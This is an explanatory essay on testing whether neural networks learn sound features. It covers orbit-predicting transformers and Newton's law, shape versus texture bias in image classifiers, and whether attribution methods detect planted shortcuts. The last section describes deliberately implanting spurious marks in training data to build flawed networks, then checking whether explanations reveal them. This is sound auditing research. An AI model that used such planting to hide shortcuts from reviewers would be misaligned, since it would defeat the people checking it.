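1. The tester makes a small dataset in which the answers depend only on the state. For orbits, each dataset had 100 examples, and each answer was a weighted sum of the six numbers, with the weights drawn at random.
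2. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the network on the dataset and records its predictions for a fixed set of other inputs.
3. The tester repeats this with many datasets, starting from the same original network each time. Vafa and colleagues used 100.
4. For each pair of inputs, the tester measures how similar the predictions are across all the datasets.
5. The tester compares these similarities with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

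If m_D(x) is the prediction for input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, the similarity of x and x′ in the orbit experiment is

−(average over D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²).

Suppose the oracle's predictions on three datasets are 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5 for orbit A, 1.1, 0.2 and −0.4 for orbit B, and −0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 for orbit C. The similarity is −0.007 for A and B, which have nearly the same state, and −1.13 for A and C, whose states differ much more. A network that had learned the theory should also treat A and B alike and C differently, whatever its individual predictions are. The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

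A simpler experiment applies the same method to a state with only five values. Someone starts at the left end of a row of five positions and at each step moves right, moves left or stays put. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers tested a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. Both had learned to predict a legal next move every time. The researchers labelled each position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned each network on examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to sequences that ended at the same position. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. The LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

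The original training can still be useful when a model scores low on the probe. On the board game Othello, a trained transformer scored no better than an untrained one. But when the researchers fine-tuned both to predict which colour had more tiles, the trained one was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%.

A more common way to look for a theory inside a network is to train a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activations that predicts some quantity, such as a planet's speed. If the probe works, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it. Probes may be able to read several rival descriptions of the state from the same activations, and Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe can't show which one the network relies on. Their own test measures what the network does with new data, but it changes the network in the process.

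### Kepler's laws also predict orbits

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits before Newton explained them. In his description, a planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. If the ellipse has half-length a and eccentricity e (how stretched it is), the planet's position is

x = a(cos E − e), y = a√(1 − e²) sin E,

where the angle E satisfies Kepler's equation, 2πt/T = E − e sin E. Here t is the time since the planet was closest to the Sun and T is the time it takes to complete an orbit. Neither force nor mass appears.

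Vafa and colleagues calculated their training orbits by solving Kepler's equation. A network that fitted an ellipse to the positions so far and predicted later positions along it would therefore have learned an appropriate method for its training task. If soundness is defined relative to the intended task, the network would not be unsound just because it does not compute forces.

A network that used Kepler's ellipses might also fail the inductive-bias probe. The ellipse, the orbital period and the planet's place on the ellipse together determine its velocity and the star's mass, so Kepler's description contains nearly everything in Newton's state except the planet's own mass. Vafa and colleagues say that their probe doesn't depend on which of two equivalent descriptions a network uses. This is true for the row of positions and for Othello, where the test only checks whether two states are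 the same. But in the orbit experiment, the answers are weighted sums of Newton's quantities, and those quantities are complicated functions of Kepler's. These sums might be hard for the network to learn from 100 examples.

The two descriptions make different predictions when the star's mass changes. Suppose a planet moves in a circle at 1 AU and its star's mass suddenly doubles. Continuing the old ellipse would keep the planet at 1 AU, but under Newton's law it would fall to within a third of an AU of the star before swinging back out. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns interventions of this kind, but new orbits like those the transformer was trained on contain no such changes.

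The defence based on Kepler requires evidence that the network uses ellipses. Vafa and colleagues found signs of a coarser description in Othello, one that suited the training task. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a board with some wrong tiles but exactly the same legal moves as the true one. They report no equivalent finding for orbits.

### Training that leads to ellipses or forces

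Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the missing law to the set-up, in which the network starts with no information that neighbouring bins are close together in space and must learn this from data. They used a linear probe on the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, to try to read each bin's coordinate from the numbers that represent it. The R² was about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. They argue that a network without a good map of space can't calculate distances, let alone forces. But the same network predicted positions almost perfectly, so it must have had precise enough information about location, perhaps in a form that a linear probe can't read.

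They then trained transformers on coordinates without bins and added noise to the earlier positions during training, which stopped small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. Linear probes gave the following results.

| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

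Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, but they are enough for a step-by-step calculation. If r(t) is the planet's position and a(t) its acceleration, then over a short interval Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

The acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass, so a network that is given only two positions has to calculate something like the force. With 100 positions, it can fit the whole curve. Networks with longer histories predicted orbits more accurately, so the training goal favoured Kepler's method when both methods were available.

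This supports the view that a network can predict orbits well by a legitimate method other than Newton's. It does not show that the original transformer did so, because Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in networks they had trained differently. Their task was also easier, since every star had the same mass. If the star's mass is unknown, as it was for Vafa and colleagues' network, two positions do not determine the acceleration, so Newton's law cannot predict the third. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks that use forces will cope better with unfamiliar situations.

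### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it measures

Perhaps the original transformer did contain information about forces, and fine-tuning removed it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe that left the network unchanged. They used 50 test sets with physical parameters outside the range of the original training data.

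| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The probe did much better on the network's activations than on the raw positions, so the network had already done part of the calculation. Fine-tuning the whole network weakened the activations' correlation with the planet's speed and distance but preserved their correlation with mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of the fine-tuning data. In the set they reconstructed, every star had the mass of our Sun, whereas the original training data covered many masses.

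Narrow data could explain the poor force predictions for our solar system. It is a weaker explanation for the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after fine-tuning on 9,000 systems whose stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. If the linear probe learned from more varied systems than the fine-tuned network did, the data may also explain part of the difference between 0.91 and 0.05.

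The probe did not recover the whole law either. Symbolic regression on its output gave 1/r² plus a leftover term involving the distance and the star's mass, rather than the product of the masses divided by r². A correlation of 0.91 also doesn't show that the network uses the force to predict the next position. One could test this by changing the activations along the direction the probe uses to predict force and checking whether the predicted orbit bends accordingly.

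Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn how a simulated supernova develops. Linear probes recovered almost no information about the supernova's energy, with correlations of about 0.2 at best, but full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. The network had presumably learned to predict the energy from the fine-tuning data.

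The choice of test depends on how people will use the network. A physicist who wants to know what the network learned from orbits should prefer a test that leaves it unchanged. A developer who plans to fine-tune it needs to know whether Newton's law survives fine-tuning, and in these experiments it did not.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve it by changing the original training. They trained similar transformers on 100,000 single-planet systems. The version that predicted forces best used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own activations for each body would change from one moment to the next. This extra objective supplied no forces or masses. They then fine-tuned each network with 25 force labels per orbit and measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and true forces (1 means the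 directions match exactly).

| Test orbits | Ordinary training | Changed training |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.544 |
| More stretched (eccentricity 0.45) | 0.308 | 0.508 |
| Star with twice the mass | 0.271 | 0.413 |

The changed training helped, but a cosine of 0.544 still corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees. The direction of the force at a given position does not depend on the star's mass, so a network that applied Newton's law would have predicted it equally well after the mass doubled. The better network was the best of nine versions, and the force results come from one training run of each. Adding the reward to training with relative positions made position forecasts more accurate but increased the drift in angular momentum, which stays constant in a real orbit.

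### Judging a network by a known theory

Both kinds of probe require a tester to choose a theory in advance. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their inductive-bias probe, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge it in linear probes. A low score on Newton's theory shows that a network does not extrapolate as the theory would. The network may be using a different valid description, or a collection of rules that work only on familiar orbits. Testers could begin to distinguish these possibilities by repeating the inductive-bias probe with answers based on the ellipse. A high score would suggest that the network is sound for predicting undisturbed orbits, though not for calculating forces.

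An accepted theory can also be wrong in detail. Mercury's elliptical orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's law predicts, and general relativity explains the difference. A network trained on real observations might learn to predict this extra rotation, and a tester who used Newton's law as the standard would then count a correct prediction as a fault.

For most tasks, people have only part of a theory. Radiologists can reject a pneumonia detector that relies on a metal token, but they can't list a few numbers that determine the diagnosis, as they could for an orbit using Newton's theory. Without such a list, no one could build the oracle that the inductive-bias probe needs.

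## Image classifiers trained to use shape instead of texture

Without a complete theory for judging an image classifier, researchers often use people as the standard. People recognise objects mainly by shape. If shape is the appropriate feature, a network that relies on it should stay accurate when snow, blur or a change of style alters the rest of the picture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported evidence for this prediction in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. Later work has disputed both the prediction and the test used to support it.

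### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. One image had a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 such images from 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories. Four ordinary networks had classified all the original pictures correctly.

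If a classifier assigns S of the images to the class of the shape and T to the class of the texture, then

shape bias = S / (S + T).

Ten people were told that there was no right or wrong answer and clicked on the category they saw. Their shape bias was 95.9%. A ResNet50 scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. The formula excludes images that a classifier assigns to neither the shape nor the texture class, so a network that chose the shape on 80 of 1,000 images, the texture on 20 and something else on 900 would have a shape bias of 80%.

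To make networks use shape, Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81%. Ordinary training does not have this effect because a network can do well on ImageNet using only small patches of each image, without learning the shape of whole objects. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels put the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of stylised ones.

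The researchers then tested ResNet50s on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of images corrupted in 15 ways by noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion. A network's score is its error relative to that of an older network, so lower is better.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary images | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
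| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 73.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to shape-based features, because noise easily distorts textures but leaves outlines fairly stable. However, the network trained only on stylised images did no better than the ordinary one on this benchmark, perhaps partly because it was less accurate on undamaged images. It did beat the ordinary network on almost all of a separate set of distortions. The network trained on both stylised and ordinary images improved most, but it had also seen twice as many images, in many more styles, so the experiment could not separate the effect of shape from the effect of variety.

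### Raising shape bias without stylising

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tried to separate the effect of learning shape from the effect of training on new styles. They trained ResNet18s on 20 ImageNet classes and used edge maps, which are black and white drawings of the outlines in a photograph, to teach shape without adding new styles. They also stylised the edge maps and blended the stylised versions with the original photographs to restore natural texture. Every network finished its training on a mixture that included ordinary photographs, and all were about 87% accurate on undamaged images.

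The table shows the classifiers' answers on 100 images whose shape and texture conflict, and their average accuracy on corrupted images. The shape bias is calculated from the numbers of shape and texture answers.

| Training images added to ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
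| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly reduced accuracy on corrupted images. Blending photographs into the stylised edge maps produced fewer shape answers but higher accuracy. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylising helps because it makes the training images more varied, and that the increase in shape bias is a by-product. They found the same pattern with 200 classes and with three other network designs. Using other training photographs instead of paintings as the source of style worked nearly as well.

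The network trained on stylised photographs has the highest shape bias of the six by the formula that Geirhos and colleagues used. Mummadi and colleagues consider the networks trained on edge maps more shape-biased, because those networks gave more shape answers and were less accurate on photographs cut into a 4 by 4 grid and shuffled. The network trained on stylised photographs was right on 35.6% of the shuffled images, compared with 28.4% for the one trained on edge maps and 23.8% for the one trained on edge maps and then stylised photographs. The correlation between shape bias and accuracy on corrupted images is about zero using the number of shape answers and about 0.4 using the formula, which is weak evidence of a link with only six networks. But the comparisons involving edge maps and blending give the same result with either measure, so shape bias alone cannot explain the gains.

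Training on edge maps may also have made the network's use of shape fragile. The outlines in edge maps are clean and complete, whereas noise adds false edges to a photograph and blur removes real ones.

### Forty-eight versions of one network

Six networks could be an unusual sample. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet50s that differed only in how other researchers had trained them. It tested each on ordinary ImageNet images, damaged or difficult images, depictions in other styles such as cartoons and sketches, and adversarial attacks. The table shows five of the networks. DeepAugment, AugMix and PixMix alter training images to make them more varied.

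| Training | Shape bias | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 76.2% | 41.1% | 24.1% |
| Stylised images only | 0.81 | 60.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.52 | 75.8% | 59.5% | 32.6% |
| PixMix (90 passes through the data) | 0.23 | 77.4% | 51.9% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.72 | 54.5% | 28.8% | 18.6% |

PixMix raised accuracy on corrupted images by more than ten percentage points but barely changed shape bias. The adversarially trained network had a high shape bias but was less accurate than the ordinary network in all three accuracy columns.

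Across all 48 networks, accuracy on ordinary images fell as shape bias rose, but shape bias showed no other regular pattern. Among networks without adversarial training, a higher shape bias went with moderately better results on changed depictions. This makes sense because a sketch has no fur or metal surface to recognise. But one of the three benchmarks of changed depictions consists of stylised images, which gives networks trained on such images an unfair advantage. On that benchmark, the network trained only on stylised images scored 91%, compared with 37% for the ordinary network. Among adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias of about 0.5 did best on changed depictions and against attacks.

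Gavrikov and Keuper also tested networks on images filtered to leave only fine detail, which people see as noise and cannot classify. Networks that could classify a few of these images generally did better on every benchmark except adversarial attacks, although the benefit levelled off. The researchers warn that fine detail might contain shortcuts, but they doubt that so many different benchmarks would share the same ones.

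These results show that a developer cannot use the shape-bias score to predict how well a ResNet50 will generalise. They do not rule out that using shape has an effect, because they are correlations within a single network design, and training methods that change shape bias also change other things.

A possible counterexample is *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025). According to its title, training modelled on how human vision develops makes AI vision both robust and shape-based. But if one change in training produces both results, we still need another experiment to tell whether the use of shape caused the robustness.

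### Removing one kind of feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding as well as its link to generalisation. They make three objections to the images and procedure that Geirhos and colleagues used:

1. The "texture" in the images often includes colours, contours and parts of objects.
2. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the picture than the shape does.
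3. People chose their answers by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

Other researchers have found support for the first two. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which the texture carries shape information from its source. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised the shape-bias scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did. The score is a poor measure of what a network has learned if it can change this much without any change to the network.

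The third objection probably matters less. Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore shape and answer by texture, and these people still showed a substantial shape bias.

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network keeps when they suppress one kind of feature in an ordinary photograph. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the patches. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and to remove colour, they converted images to greyscale. Twenty people and twelve networks classified 800 images from 16 categories, and the people chose from written labels instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images. CLIP is a network trained on images paired with text.

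| Classifier | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Better training greatly reduced this reliance without changing the networks' design, and CLIP's results were closest to people's.

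However, the comparison between shape and texture is uneven. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about 0.52 of the texture and shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left about 0.18 of the shape, where 1 is the unaltered image. The network may have coped better with smoothing because about half of the texture remained. Shuffling also creates false edges where patches meet. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate features perfectly and that their methods may introduce such artefacts.

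The two groups also use "texture" differently. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. Such a region can include repeated small shapes, so they counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a bottle texture. Some of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape would therefore be texture under this definition. Both sets of results suggest that ordinary networks depend heavily on small parts of the image.

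### Why the two tests can disagree

Even with perfect images and agreed definitions, the tests could give different results, because one measures which cue the network follows when cues conflict and the other measures whether it can still classify images when a cue is missing.

A network can favour texture over shape without depending on texture. Suppose a network adds up points for each class, and in an ordinary photograph of an elephant, "elephant" gets 2 points from the shape and 3 from the skin. For an image with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin, "cat" gets 2 points and "elephant" gets 3, so the network classifies it as an elephant. If it treats all classes this way, its shape bias is 0%. But if a tester removes the texture from an ordinary photograph of an elephant, "elephant" still gets 2 points and no other class gets any, so the classification is still correct. The network therefore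 keeps all its accuracy without texture, and it would also do so if the tester removed the shape instead.

A second network uses the outline whenever it is clear and otherwise uses texture. The conflict images are made from objects on white backgrounds, so their outlines are all clear and the network's shape bias is 100%. But if outlines are clear in only 60% of ordinary photographs, the network still depends on texture for the other 40% and has to guess when texture is removed.

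Which test is more useful depends on the change a developer expects. If a new environment might pair familiar shapes with unfamiliar textures, as in a shop that sells elephant-patterned cushions, the developer needs to know which cue the classifier follows. If fog or a cheap camera might remove fine texture, the suppression test is more relevant.

### Is shape bias a good measure of soundness?

The weak link between shape bias and generalisation has two possible explanations. A network may be conceptually sound, in that it uses appropriate features, and still generalise badly. Alternatively, shape bias may be a poor measure of soundness, in which case these experiments provide little evidence about the link between soundness and generalisation.

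The second explanation deserves to be taken seriously. An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, unlike a copyright tag or a snowy background, so a network that uses it may be sound. Some things also have no characteristic outline. Burgert and colleagues found that networks relied unusually little on local shape for some ImageNet classes, including guacamole, stone walls and zebras. They also found that networks trained on satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour. Pathologists use colour to judge stained tissue samples, so they would not want a network to ignore it.

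A high shape bias doesn't rule out shortcuts either. The ResNet50 trained against ℓ2 perturbations of radius 5 has a shape bias of 0.69 in Gavrikov and Keuper's measurements, yet it lost almost twice as much accuracy as an ordinary ResNet50 when backgrounds were misleading. The conflict images test only whether the model classifies by shape or by texture, so they can't measure how much it relies on an object's background.

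Running the suppression test and tests of background reliance on all 48 networks could help distinguish between the explanations. If these tests predicted generalisation much better than shape bias does, the problem would mainly be with shape bias as a measure. If they did no better, that would strengthen the case that soundness is insufficient.

### The right feature on a new camera

Sound features can fail in principle, as when the new device in the invented example added 2 to the core measurement. An image classifier could fail in a similar way. Suppose a network classifies photographs of cats and dogs by how pointed the ears are. Cats score 0.8, dogs score 0.4, and the network labels any score above 0.6 "cat". A hazy lens halves the contrast, which halves the scores to 0.4 and 0.2, so the network labels every animal "dog". The feature still separates cats from dogs perfectly, and doubling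 the scores would correct every mistake.

Mummadi and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles this repair. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which bring each feature's signal z to a standard scale and then adjust it:

output = γ · (z − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned during training. The researchers took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only γ and β on images with one type of corruption, leaving the filters that detect features unchanged.

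| Corruption | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 43.0% | 77.3% |
| Frost | 66.6% | 81.0% |
| Pixelation | 78.5% | 87.0% |

The network already contained features that were useful under these corruptions, but it did not use them well. The retraining used labelled examples of the corruption in the test, so it is not a practical defence against unknown corruptions. The result also does not show that the network relied on the right features from the start, because changing γ can strengthen one feature and suppress another, as well as correct their scale. Retraining γ and β on stylised images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. A conflict test on the networks retrained for blur or noise would help to show whether they used the same features as before.

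A model's probabilities can also become miscalibrated, meaning that they no longer match how often it is right, even if it reads every image correctly. In the pneumonia study, 34.2% of the X-rays from one hospital and 1.2% of those from another showed the disease. If the signs of pneumonia look the same at both, an X-ray that justifies a probability of 50% at the first hospital justifies only about 2.3% at the second, because the disease is much rarer there. A model that kept the first hospital's probabilities would raise many false alarms at the second, although it would rank the patients within each hospital as well as before.

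Lower resolution is harder to correct. If an ear shrinks from 40 pixels to 10, a network may fail because its filters are tuned to larger ears, and enlarging the image might help. But if the details that distinguish two breeds of dog have disappeared, no classifier can recover them from the image. Preparing images for a test can also remove detail. The images in ImageNet-C already have the right size, but Gavrikov and Keuper point out that some researchers resize and crop them again. They also warn that differences in how programs decode JPEG files can cause significant errors. To keep differences in image preparation from affecting the scores, they tested all 48 networks on the same system.

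## Planted shortcuts: can a test of conceptual soundness find them?

A test of conceptual soundness can be faulty, as the shape-bias score may be. Ordinary networks are little help in checking one because nobody knows for certain which features they use, so researchers build networks with a known fault and see whether the test finds it.

### Building a network with a known fault

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag in the images, but nobody has told her this. To find out whether explanations of the network's answers would reveal the problem, they used the following procedure:

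1. They added an artificial mark to the training images of one class.
2. They trained a network on the altered images.
3. They confirmed that the network used the mark.
4. They compared its explanations with those of a normal network, both for images with the mark and for images without it.

The marks were a tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. The networks estimated a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or identified dog breeds.

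To confirm that a network used a mark, the researchers added the mark to unmarked images that the network had assigned to other classes. They then calculated the share that the network now assigned to the marked class. If adding the tag to 200 hand X-rays made the network label 180 of them "pre-puberty", this share would be 0.9. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if the share was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every mark and class. The experiments therefore compare extreme cases and do not show how well the tests detect partial reliance.

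### Attribution

Integrated gradients is a common attribution method. It compares an input x with a baseline x̄, often an all-black image. If S is the network's score for a class, the attribution of feature i is

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline to the real image. The integral averages the effect of a small change in feature i along the way, and the formula multiplies this average by the feature's total change.

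Suppose a pneumonia detector's score is S = c + 2ct, where c is the cloudiness of the lungs and t is 1 if the image has a tag and 0 otherwise. For an X-ray with c = 1 and t = 1, start from a baseline of zero and raise both features together, so that each equals α as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to cloudiness is 1 + 2α, which averages 2, and the slope with respect to the tag is 2α, which averages 1. Cloudiness therefore gets an attribution of 2 and the tag gets 1, which add up to the score of 3.

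If a tester erases the tag instead, the score falls from 3 to 1, so the tag appears to be worth 2 points. Both figures are correct, because the tag matters more when the lungs are cloudy and integrated gradients divides this joint effect between the two features.

The baseline can also hide a feature. If a pixel is black in both the image and the baseline, xᵢ − x̄ᵢ is zero and so is the attribution, however strongly the network responds to that pixel. With a black baseline, this test would therefore miss a black border on an X-ray.

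More generally, integrated gradients can give the background the same attribution in two networks that respond to it differently. Suppose the brightness of the background, b, affects the score only through a separate term g(b). The background's attribution is then g(b) − g(0), which depends only on the two endpoints. If one network has g(b) = b and another has g(b) = 3b − 2b², the background's attribution is 1 in both for an image with b = 1. But dimming the background slightly lowers the first network's score and raises the second's.

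A reviewer who has only this attribution must give the same answer about both networks, so any method of predicting the direction of the change is right at most half the time on at least one of them, which is no better than guessing. This argument assumes that both networks are possible. It applies to the effect of a small change, not to how the score compares with the baseline. A reviewer can avoid this limit by changing the background and observing the result.

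### Concepts and influential training images

With concept activation methods, a reviewer tests a feature that a person can name, such as a hospital tag. The reviewer collects images with and without the tag and records the network's activations in one layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets, and its weights give a direction v in the space of activations. The network's sensitivity to the concept is

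∇S · v,

where ∇S lists how quickly the class score changes with each activation.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8). If ∇S is (2, 1), the sensitivity is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so adding a little more of the concept raises the score. If ∇S is (4, −3), the sensitivity is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The tag may be equally easy to read from the activations in both cases, but in the second, a small change along v does not affect the score.

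Information can therefore be present in a network without affecting its answer, so a successful probe cannot show a hospital whether a diagnosis depends on the tag. The linear probes that recovered forces from the orbit-predicting transformer had the same limitation.

Another method ranks the training images by how much each influences the network's error on a test image. If the highest-ranked images all have the same tag as the test image, the reviewer may suspect that the network relies on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues point out that the reviewer must choose a test image with the tag and then notice what the top images have in common.

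### Intervention

In an intervention test, a tester changes one feature and measures how the network's output changes. Adebayo and colleagues did this by adding the planted marks to confirm that the network used them. Swapping chest X-rays between patients is another example.

The tester must know what to change and be able to change it without altering anything else. A hospital tag is easy to paste into an image, but a difference between two scanners may affect every pixel. Removing a feature can also make an image look unnatural, and a network may react to that rather than to the missing feature.

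A test that removes one shortcut at a time can miss shortcuts that are redundant. Suppose a network identifies the hospital from either a metal token or the contrast of the image, and its score depends on whichever signal is stronger. If the two are equally strong, removing either one leaves the score unchanged because the other is still there. A tester will discover the shortcut only by removing both. The pneumonia data posed this problem, since many separate regions of an X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital.

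### What explanations revealed

Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each attribution map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the planted tag. They treat scores from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity, and a score of 1 means the maps are identical. For images with the tag, the table gives the result for the network that used the tag, followed by the result for the normal network.

| Attribution method | Bone development | Dog breeds |
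|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it. But on the dog photographs they highlighted it almost as much when the network didn't use it, and the plain gradient highlighted it slightly more than when the network did. A reviewer who saw the tag highlighted could wrongly conclude that the normal network was relying on it. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the attribution methods reliably showed that a network was using it.

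The engineer in the original example might have only images without the tag. On hand X-rays without the tag, the maps from the two networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. However, by their rule of thumb, values below 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the maps did differ for most methods. To interpret this, we would need to know how much the maps of two normal networks differ.

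Concept activation raised fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it did poorly on the blur. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for the two networks did not differ significantly. Automatic methods can propose concepts by dividing images into segments and grouping similar ones. According to Adebayo and colleagues, one such method could find the tag but not the blur.

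They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious features. The table shows the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, warning |
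|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the shortcut network. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores still rated the shortcut network one point lower than the normal one, so the explanations were of some use. But a rating of 3 is neutral and would not necessarily stop anyone from using the network.

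### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. They made ideal heat maps and pure-noise heat maps for a simple task with hearts and ovals, then compared each set with the correct explanation using the measure from Adebayo and colleagues. The ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965, so someone who saw only the noise's score might think it was an excellent explanation.

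Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the scale seems to depend heavily on the images and settings. This criticism weakens the evidence from their similarity scores, including the apparent false alarms on dog photographs, but does not affect the ratings that people gave.

Cardozo and colleagues propose replacing the human reviewer with a classifier. For each planted mark, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart using explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the remaining networks. An accuracy of 50% would mean the explanations contained no information the classifier could use.

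The table gives the classifier's accuracy with integrated gradients on two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites (flat) and 3dshapes (three-dimensional). The last two columns cover only images that lacked the mark and did not belong to the class associated with it.

| Planted mark | dSprites, all images | 3dshapes, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
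|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 100% | 59.0% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 99.6% | 68.9% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 98.7% | 61.0% | 98.4% |

The classifier could often identify a shortcut network from its response to an image unrelated to the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues say that people could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in these heat maps.

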